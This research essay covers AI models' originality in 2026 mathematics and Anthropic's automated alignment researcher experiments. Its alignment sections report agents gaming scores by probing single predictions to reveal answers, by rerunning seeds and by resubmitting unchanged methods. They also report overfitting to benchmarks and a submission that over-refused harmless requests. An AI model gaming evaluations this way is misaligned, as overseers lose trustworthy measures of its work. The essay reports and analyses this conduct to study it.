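Models trained only on old text are much less capable than current ones, partly because there is less old text and much of it contains scanning errors. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on the output of ordinary scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. If Talkie, one of these models, fails to invent the helicopter, that will probably be because it isn't a very good model. A success would be more informative, if the researchers didn't give the answer away in their questions. Anyone who knows general relativity will find it hard to ask a model trained on text up to 1911 about gravity without hinting at the theory.

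Priced guidance would help here, because it counts the bits in every hint that the guide gives. Researchers could measure how many bits of guidance a model trained on text up to 1911 needs to reach general relativity, then repeat the test with models whose training text ends in later years. A fall of 20 bits between two otherwise similar models would suggest that the text from the years between them had made the idea roughly a million times more likely. This would approximate the comparison needed to answer the question of consensus, between models trained with and without a community's discussion. The comparison is approximate because each bit count gives only a bound on the probability.

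Historical cases could also help distinguish anticipating a research community from departing from it. Alonzo Church solved the main problem in Turing's 1936 paper independently and slightly earlier, by a different method, so that result was within reach of the field at the time. Chester Carlson, by contrast, spent years looking for a company that would take an interest in xerography. Researchers could collect many ideas of both kinds and compare how easily a model arrives at them. If the model easily reached only the ideas that several people had at about the same time, it would be good at predicting its community but not at going beyond it.

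## What solved open problems in mathematics show

In 2026, AI models disproved several conjectures that most specialists believed. Disproving them is a harder test than predicting a field's next papers, because a model that only repeated the consensus of its training community would have supported the conjectures. Outcomes in mathematics are also unusually clear, because programs such as Lean can check every step of a proof and mathematicians had often written down their expectations long before any model tried the problem.

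But a correct proof isn't necessarily a new one, as OpenAI had learned in public the year before.

### Ten solutions that already existed

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the many open problems Paul Erdős left behind. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved 10 of the unsolved problems and made progress on 11 others. According to *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026), GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published, and Weil took the post down. Live in the Future (2026) quotes Bloom as calling the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation".

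Finding a forgotten solution is useful, but it is retrieval. Weil's mistake was the word "unsolved". A proof checker would not have caught it, because a published proof is just as correct when a model finds it again. A minor problem can stay on a list of open problems because its maintainer hasn't seen the solution. That is much less likely for a famous problem that specialists have worked on for decades.

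### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about $2n$ such pairs if neighboring points are one unit apart. Shrinking the grid so that a longer distance becomes one unit can give more. Before shrinking, a point in a large grid has four others at distance 1, but 12 at distance 5, because $3^2+4^2=5^2$, and 16 at distance $\sqrt{65}$. With the best choice of distance for each $n$, the number of pairs grows like $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ for some constant $C$, only slightly faster than $n$ itself.

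Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that the number of pairs could not grow as fast as $n^{1+\delta}$ for any fixed $\delta > 0$. He offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. Alon, Bloom and colleagues write in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that perhaps most experts believed him. One of them, Timothy Gowers, had thought about the problem a little, but it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

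In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. Will Sawin, another of the nine mathematicians who wrote the remarks, showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. With that value, multiplying the number of points by $10^{100}$ would multiply the pairs per point by only about 25, but any fixed positive $\delta$ disproves Erdős's conjecture.

People contributed little to finding the proof. OpenAI ran a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the model produced this proof in a single attempt. Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to improve the explanation, and the nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof.

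The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. Erdős kept this number system fixed and got more pairs by using more and more primes. The model instead kept the primes fixed and used a sequence of larger and larger number systems. Sawin explains that people could easily have missed this because replacing Erdős's number system with any other fixed one gives the same bound, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample with number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

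Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, as saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Arul Shankar, one of the nine, thinks the result shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". The two may not disagree by much, because number theorists already knew how to build the required towers of number systems and had used them in coding theory and sphere packing, but nobody had used them on this problem.

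Melanie Matchett Wood, also among the nine, believes that the same group would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent reading the model's. They had no reason to look, since they thought the conjecture was true. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that a problem's reputation for difficulty can also lead people to spend less time on it. Shankar noticed that most of the model's reasoning went into trying to build a counterexample. So the model could use the relevant number theory, and it also put most of its effort into a search that the consensus had discouraged people from making.

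Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the length of the hints an expert would need to find it, much as *Priced Guidance* does for models. His first hint is to look for a counterexample. He argues that this should count for more than the one bit needed to choose between a counterexample and a proof, because it is surprising. An expert who gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false would need 4.3 bits. His next hint is to generalize the best known construction, and Sawin supplied a third about using number systems of increasing size. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and much shorter than the list for Guth and Katz's proof, which nearly settled a related Erdős problem. He had at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he was relieved to learn that it hadn't. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample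 by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to require a major new idea.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions can all be true at once, where each condition has a form like "A or B or not C". With $n$ variables, there are $2^n$ combinations of true and false. In August 2026, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, the best known algorithm needed about $1.307^n$ steps, or roughly $2^{0.386n}$. For 100 variables, that is about 400 billion steps, compared with about $10^{30}$ combinations.

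Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that progress of this kind has a limit. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is a fixed $c$ above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps. Computer scientists then used it to show that many other problems are hard.

The earlier expectation was weaker here than for unit distances, since many people treated the hypothesis as a working assumption. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in the strong version of the hypothesis, but that researchers were unlikely to disprove it soon. Disproving the ordinary version would also disprove the strong one, so he can't have thought that the ordinary version was more likely to be disproved.

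Ten years later it fell. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, apart from a much smaller factor, as

$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows, so the exponent eventually drops below $cn$ for any fixed $c$, but only when $n$ is extremely large. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the algorithm with this running time tries every combination unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

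Anthropic's model also found a refutation. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, writing 14 million tokens (about ten million words). Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Anthropic describes OpenAI's result as independent and concurrent.

The hypothesis had stood for 27 years before models from two companies refuted it in the same month. When several groups solve an old problem at nearly the same time, the necessary ideas were probably already public, as a commenter quoted earlier argued about human research. Another explanation is that both models had just become capable enough to find the missing step, whether it combined known ideas or required a new one. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, so specialists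 could find a proof once they knew that one existed. That doesn't mean the argument was obvious, and Tsimerman warned in the remarks on unit distances that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

### Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a table of numbers. The method taught in school for multiplying two $n\times n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a faster one, and researchers have since tried to find the lowest possible exponent, which they call $\omega$. It can't be below 2, because the answer alone has $n^2$ entries.

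| Exponent | Where it comes from | Work multiplies by this when $n$ doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | School method | 8 |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 7 |
| 2.371 | Record before October 2026 | 5.17 |
| 2.25 | OpenAI, 2026 | 4.76 |
| 2 | Widely expected | 4 |

Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues in theoretical computer science often expressed "extreme confidence" that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2. He used to object that neither side had a strong argument. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent is at most 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the 111-page paper OpenAI released on November 24 with the other half of the result, that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

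Aaronson found the second half more shocking. He had never expected any bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. Such a proof is also the sort of result that Gowers could not have attributed to luck. A model might find a faster algorithm by trying enough of them, but a proof that no faster one exists has to cover all the algorithms that nobody has tried.

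Specialists have studied the October half in detail. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) explains that the previous records came from refining a method that starts with a 1990 identity by Coppersmith and Winograd, while OpenAI's proof starts with polynomial multiplication. The proof then uses a theory that Strassen developed in the 1980s. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) identifies as a central ingredient a principle for separating blocks of a calculation that share one factor. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) credits the proof with "new ideas" and also shows that no combination of these ingredients can give a better bound. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) also singles out a key technical breakthrough.

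This result goes further than the unit distance proof, which was a new application of familiar tools. Specialists found a new tool within this result's old framework. Less is known about how much people guided the model on this problem.

### How to tell a discovery from a search result

The strongest evidence that these proofs are new is that specialists read them closely, compared them with earlier work, and found no earlier proofs of the same theorems. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the unit distance problem, so a published disproof of the conjecture could hardly have gone unnoticed for decades. The solutions that GPT-5 found in 2025 were to much less famous problems.

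A theorem can be new even if some of the ideas in its proof are not. The October bound on matrix multiplication came in a release of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) used an AI system to read the work on 38 of the most prominent problems and search for precedents for the main techniques. The system labeled many techniques as new, many others as new combinations of known tools, and one as incremental. These labels are provisional because the searches were incomplete and software often fails to find the source of a reworded idea.

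Xie also lists uncited precursors. For example, part of the matrix multiplication argument follows a template from a 2026 paper by Alman and Li. The published summary of the model's reasoning for a proof about charged particles cites a related work by Cheverry and Ibrahim six times, but the finished paper never mentions it. Anyone who read only the paper might have credited the model with their idea, which is a good argument for Mossel's demand that companies publish full transcripts. Wood makes a related point about the unit distance proof, which also left out closely related earlier work. Mathematicians would assume that a person who did this didn't know the work, but a model has in some sense read all of it.

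Ideas can also reach a model through the people who run it. In September 2026, Quanta Magazine reports, OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents, directed by mathematicians, to show that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Lean confirmed the proof. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denies this. The dispute doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but if people supplied the approach, the proof isn't evidence that a model would have thought of it. The unit distance proof and Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm are therefore better cases for judging originality.

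### What a checker adds

A model doesn't need to be right very often if something can reliably pick out its correct attempts. The earlier formula for repeated requests, $1-(1-p)^N$, also applies to proofs, as long as the attempts are independent. With $p=0.001$ and $N=3{,}000$, the chance of at least one correct proof is 95%. On average, there would be three correct proofs and 2,997 wrong ones. Suppose human readers accept every correct proof but also 1% of the wrong ones. They would accept about 33 proofs, 30 of them wrong, so an accepted proof would have only a 9% chance of being right. A checker that never accepts a wrong proof removes this problem.

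Lean comes close to this, but Gasarch (2026) points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, in which case Lean confirms a different theorem from the one intended. A person therefore still has to read the statement, though this is far less work than reading the proof. Szeider read the Lean statement of OpenAI's 3-SAT result and found that it correctly expresses what OpenAI intended. Its running time is slightly weaker, but still enough to refute the hypothesis.

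The calculation is too optimistic if the attempts resemble each other. Suppose that a conjecture is false, and that there is a 90% chance that the model is so convinced of it that every attempt looks for a proof. All of those attempts fail. There is a 10% chance that every attempt looks for a counterexample, and then each one succeeds 1% of the time. The average chance of success per attempt is still 0.001, but repetition helps much less:

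| Attempts | Chance of a success if independent | Chance of a success if all share one approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 10% |

After the first few hundred attempts, further attempts add almost nothing to the chance of success. Mode collapse can therefore lower that chance even when a perfect checker is available. The remedy in this example is simple: if the user asks for a counterexample in 300 of the 3,000 attempts, the chance of success returns to 95%.

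Real problems also differ in difficulty, which limits what repeated attempts can achieve in a similar way. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems it was given before the October release, which implies a total of more than 3,700 problems. More attempts would probably solve some of the others, but this success rate is no reason to expect that they would solve all of them.

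### What is left of the retrieval view

Models disproved the unit distance conjecture, which most experts believed, and showed that the matrix multiplication exponent is not 2, although many experts were sure it was. These cases refute the claim that models can only return the consensus of their training communities.

These results count less against Jeremy Howard's revised view that models combine known things well but can't go beyond them. The unit distance proof fits that description. The matrix multiplication proof fits it less well because specialists found new ideas in it, although someone determined to call those ideas a combination probably could. Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, doubts that the distinction matters much. In May he had suggested that the unit distance result might be a rare event, partly because the mathematics it needed was already known.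 By September he had dropped that view and suspected that 99% of all theorems use known mathematics.

A harder standard is to produce a new theory that other mathematicians go on to use. Xie found no new foundational theory in the 38 cases, but used a lemma from one of them to derive a further result about circuits. Experts disagree about how far this will go. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow still believed that settling P versus NP requires techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. In December, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that nobody should expect AI to settle the question soon. But after the matrix multiplication result, Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

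These results don't show how a model responds to a single ordinary question. If someone had asked an assistant in early 2026 whether the unit distance conjecture was true, it would probably have said that most experts thought so, which was accurate but gave no hint of a counterexample. The proofs came from internal models that worked at length on precisely stated problems, and the public hears mostly about the successes. In a field without proofs, a model might produce equally good ideas at the same rate, but people would have to use judgment to separate them from the bad ones.

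## What AI agents propose when alignment research can be scored

In 2026, teams of AI agents outscored human researchers on two sets of alignment problems, mostly by improving on methods that people had already published. Both sets had a numerical score, so the agents could try many ideas and keep the ones that scored well. A score is a weaker check than a proof checker like Lean, because a method can raise the score without solving the underlying problem.

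Anthropic ran both studies. Claude models acted as automated alignment researchers (AARs), which propose, run and revise alignment experiments by themselves. The code is public, but no independent team appears to have replicated either study.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may eventually have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Researchers simulate this by having a weak model teach a stronger one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem. A student model with 4 billion parameters had to learn from a teacher with 0.5 billion which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The agents could see only the teacher's unreliable guesses, not the correct answers.

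The agents tried to maximize the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75. EleutherAI, a research group, points out that a student scores 0 if it imitates its teacher perfectly, mistakes included. A good method has to use the teacher's guesses without passing on the mistakes in them.

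Two members of the team spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

This comparison gives the agents an advantage. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would work 112. The people were also tuning existing methods to provide a baseline, whereas the agents could propose anything. In *takes on automating alignment*, a LessWrong contributor suggests that people could have outperformed the agents if they had run as many experiments. That may be true, but having agents run the experiments is much cheaper, at about $22 per agent-hour.

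The agents could also submit predictions to the test as often as they liked. Some exploited this by changing the prediction for a single example and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Others trained the same method with many random starting points and kept the highest-scoring result. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the team disqualified the hacks it detected. Even without cheating, picking the best of many scores on the same test exaggerates performance, so the true figure is probably somewhat below 0.97.

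### Nine agents without directions

Each of the nine agents had started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training examples. Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without suggestions. They had Claude sort every idea into one of 11 families of methods, and used entropy to measure how evenly the agents' current ideas were spread across these families. The agents without suggestions soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. These agents still reached almost three times the human score, but fell well short of 0.97.

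Exploring more widely seems to have helped a lot, although there was only one team of each kind, so luck could explain part of the difference. The agents made much less progress when they were guided in more detail, by a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Those ideas clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded principled failed when the agents tried them.

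### An "alien" idea with a precedent

Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas intuitive but called a few "alien". Their example, Overlap Density, selects which of the teacher's labels to train the student on. It scores examples using the student's internal representations, favoring those whose label is predictable from the representation and whose closest neighbors have the same label. It also favors examples that resemble many others, and those on which the teacher's confidence is fairly high but short of certainty. The student trains on the top-scoring half. Overlap Density had a PGR of 0.75.

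*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) had already described a similar idea under the same name, overlap density. Overlap density measures how often examples contain both an easy pattern, which the weak model can use, and a hard one, which only the strong model can use. The weak model usually labels these examples correctly because of the easy pattern, and the strong model can then learn the hard pattern from them. To find them, the paper's algorithm picks out the examples on which the weak model is unsure, which probably contain only the hard pattern. It then looks for similar examples among those on which the weak model is confident.

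The two algorithms calculate different things, so the agent did not copy the method step by step. But the problem, the name and the plan of selecting examples that suit a weak teacher had all been published more than a year before the agents' results. The shared name makes it unlikely that the agent reached the idea entirely independently, so Overlap Density looks more like a variation on a published idea than an alien one.

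Another method scored higher, at 0.93, by combining a known technique for finding a "truth direction" inside a model with an evolutionary search over some of the model's weights.

### Moving the methods elsewhere

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 for checking math answers and 0.47 for checking code. The other scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse at code. These results are better evidence than the original 0.97 that the agents had found a real improvement, because the agents had not developed the methods on these tasks.

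The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training system. According to the full report, it was EM Posterior, which had scored 0.78. EM Posterior estimates where the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels using the student's own preferences. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to help, and the method improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary, however, calls the method tested the agents' most effective one, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it the winning one.

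The trial supports the team's impression that the agents' ideas often depend on peculiarities of the models and data they worked with, but it does not show how the 0.97 method would have performed.

### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a wider range of problems than the April study. Wen and Kirchner had worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent check on the first. It covered ten alignment failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce it by retraining a small open model.

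Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks partly because research on them is safer to automate. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) had argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated researchers can be dangerous when people have to judge the results themselves and may miss errors.

The score for each failure combined three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed, and then took the geometric mean. If a method closes 60%, 60% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, its score is

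$$(0.6\times0.6\times0.1)^{1/3}\approx 33\%$$

If it makes no progress on the third, its score is zero. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip and could not copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods did well in almost every test with Petri, a tool in which a language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

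However, all ten retrained models scored lower on a test of following instructions, and five of them lost between 9.5 and 12 points. The check on general abilities missed these drops because it could reliably detect only those larger than about 11 to 13 points.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap on Petri's tests, compared with 72% for the released version, which received Anthropic's full alignment training.

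The report first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures. The new title is more accurate, since researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures.

### Following the literature

On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on work published in 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, usually the best-known form of it. This is the clearest sign in either study that agents prefer the approach that dominates the literature.

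How narrow this is depends on how broadly one defines a method. Preference optimization is a large family that covers much of ordinary alignment training. Differences among the sycophancy methods also affected the results. When Chen and colleagues allowed only plain supervised fine-tuning, the best method closed 6.0% of the gap, compared with 26.4% without restrictions. The best unrestricted method used activation steering, which alters a model's internal state as it writes, to get less sycophantic answers. It then trained the model to give such answers without the steering. The method improved on a familiar idea by combining two known techniques.

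*IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a similar pattern in machine learning research. Agents took up the directions that people pursued in papers from 2026, but their proposals matched almost none of the human approaches or research plans.

The convergence is also weak evidence of what the models had learned in training. Before each run, four other Claude agents surveyed the literature on the failure, and the AARs read this survey. An AAR that chose the best-known method may have been following the survey.

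The agents could also see each other's results and code on a shared forum. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) notes that such interaction can make agents converge too early. Chen and colleagues removed the forum and the survey in separate sycophancy runs. Scores fell by about six points without the forum and nearly nine without the survey, but repeated runs under the same conditions varied by more than these drops. Knowing whether agents without a survey still settle on the same method would be more useful for the question of consensus.

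### Twenty-eight researchers with no second attempt

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

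The researchers never saw a score, while an agent could look at its results and fix a method that made no progress on one benchmark. The same flaw gave a human idea a final score of zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison between agents and researchers. The agents' early proposals usually did not beat the best human idea, so much of their advantage must have come from being able to try again.

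The agents' result for each failure is also the best of roughly 150. If 150 methods all really closed 50% of the gap and the measurements had a standard error of 5 points, the best one would appear to close about 63%. Some agents tried to exploit this noise by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. This happened in 26 of the 39 attempts in which Chen and colleagues found cheating, out of 1,601 in total. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure.

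On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human ideas closed 20% on average. This compares the best results of long searches with typical first attempts. The best agent method in the main run closed 82% of the gap and was only 20% better than the best human idea, so the best human idea must have closed between 60% and 70%.

The model in this test, Gemma 2 2B, correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked plainly, but it may go along with a different answer when a user offers a tip for the answer they want. Both proposals collect the model's answers to plain questions and train it to give the same answers under pressure. The human researcher added a temporary instruction to be honest and concentrated on questions where the model had given in. The agent added pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a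 statement is true or false, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods instead of contradicting everything.

The agent named its method "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing", which makes it sound less familiar than it is. Its proposal and one by an experienced researcher both cite the same earlier paper on training models to answer consistently, and both extend that paper's technique. On this problem, the researcher followed the literature as closely as the agent did. The rules required researchers to come up with the concept themselves but let them use AI assistants to find papers and write up their ideas, which may have made the two proposals more alike.

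### Requiring unfamiliar ideas

Chen and colleagues repeated the search on sycophancy and power seeking with one added rule. Before an agent could train a model, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for earlier work, rated how surprising the agent's proposal was out of 100, and rejected it if it scored 60 or lower. A score of 21 to 40 means an obvious combination of standard techniques, and 61 to 80 means something most researchers would not think to try.

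| Novelty score | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Agents' winning method | 39 | 42 |
| Agents' winning method with the novelty filter | 64 | 66 |

Without the filter, the agents' winning ideas were about as novel as the human ideas by this measure. With the filter, the agents did much better than both the unfiltered agents and the people. The agents usually choose familiar methods, but they seem able to use others when the rules require it.

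How far they departed from it is less certain, because AI models produced all of these scores. Sonnet 5 applied the filter and was also one of the three models that scored the results. The agents could resubmit rejected proposals without limit, so they may have partly learned what the judge accepts. The judges may also have missed precedents that were worded differently, as models often did in the earlier experiment with disguised papers.

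The benefits were mixed. On the benchmarks, the filtered search beat the ordinary one on sycophancy and matched it on power seeking. In Petri's tests, the filtered method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, where it was barely better than no training. Chen and colleagues ran the filtered search only once for each failure, so chance may explain some of these differences. If the power-seeking result holds up, the ordinary search missed a safer method because it stayed with familiar ones.

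### Five human ideas instead of one

Starting agents from human ideas is another possible way to widen the search. Thirty runs that each began with a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues point out that this doesn't show human ideas are useless, since every agent had read the human literature.

On jailbreaks, they compared teams of five agents that started with no human idea, one shared idea or five different ideas, and ran each kind of team seven times. They sorted the teams' methods into eight families. Teams with five ideas began with 1.9 bits of entropy, equivalent to an even spread over 3.7 families, while teams with one shared idea began with 1.5 bits, equivalent to 2.8 families.

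The advantage was gone after about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families, roughly the value you get when 10 of every 11 methods belong to the same family. Their scores did not clearly differ either, though the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

This is hard to reconcile with the April study, in which different starting points seemed to help a lot. A vague direction may keep an agent occupied for longer than a specific idea, which it can try and abandon within a few attempts. The August instructions explicitly allowed agents to abandon the human idea if something else clearly worked better. The April team with directions may also have been lucky. The August result deserves more weight because the researchers repeated it seven times, but it covers only one failure.

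### Whether the agents were wrong to converge

If one method is the best, good researchers should converge on it. Some evidence suggests the agents were responding sensibly to their results. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, they switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization once the latter scored better. Across the ten failures, the variety of ideas fell slightly during a run while the best score kept rising.

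A rising score is less reassuring if the models are no longer getting safer. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran Petri on methods from different points in the benchmark ranking. Petri's scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

| Place in the benchmark ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
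| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking already had nearly all of the benefit that Petri could detect, so the agents may have spent much of their effort raising benchmark scores without making the models noticeably safer. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to show whether the benefit stops growing further up the ranking or only grows more slowly.

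Other experiments suggest that agents optimize for the particular test they are scored on. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third, widening the gap by 11.9%. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which used recordings of Quran recitation, programs written by Claude had error scores 1.6 to 2 times as high on held-out recordings as on the ones the agents had optimized for. The experimenters had told the agents that a held-out set existed and that memorizing would not help.

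Converging is a reasonable way to maximize a fixed score, but it is a problem when the score only roughly measures what the researchers want. On average, the August teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. Researchers could stop refining the favorite method around then and spend the remaining time on unfamiliar ones, judging them with tests the agents had not optimized for.

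People would still have to anticipate what could go wrong in order to choose the tests. In a week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, the agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behavior at once. The top submission scored 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the best one that passed every check, but it refused harmless requests more often. The researchers rejected it because they had thought to measure such refusals before the search began.

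## Alignment ideas that no benchmark can score

Much alignment work has no quick test of whether an idea is right, so new ideas are only as useful as the judgment of whoever evaluates them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. For example, an agent would have no score to improve if it had to decide whether a formal definition of honesty captures what people mean by the word.

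*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls such questions conceptual because nobody can look up the answers and no accepted method settles them, but people can make progress by weighing arguments. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* pointed out that people who make AI more capable can fall back on objective measures such as revenue and try again after a failure, while alignment researchers have only fallible judgment and may not get a second try.

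### Why judging becomes the bottleneck

Suppose a model proposes 100 ideas, and 5 of them are both new and sound. A judge who is right 60% of the time, about good and bad ideas alike, accepts 3 of the 5 good ideas and 38 of the other 95.

| How often the judge is right | Good ideas accepted | Bad ideas accepted | Share of accepted ideas that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 38 | 7% |
| 80% | 4 | 19 | 17% |
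| 95% | 4.75 | 4.75 | 50% |
| 99% | 4.95 | 0.95 | 84% |

Generating more ideas doesn't help the weakest judge, who would accept 410 out of 1,000, and still only 7% of those would be good. A better generator helps a little. If 10 of every 100 ideas generated were good, the share of good ideas among those accepted would rise to 14%.

Whether many weak judges could replace a strong one depends on how independent their mistakes are. If their mistakes were fully independent, a majority vote among about 130 judges who are each right 60% of the time would be right 99% of the time. If they all made the same mistakes, 130 judges would be no better than one. Copies of a single model are probably closer to the second case. Mathematicians avoid most of this problem because the proof checker Lean rejects wrong proofs.

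### How well experts and models judge proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and models can pick the better of two AI safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 experiment proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence, with four researchers scoring each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The paper measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, which would happen half the time by chance.

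| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

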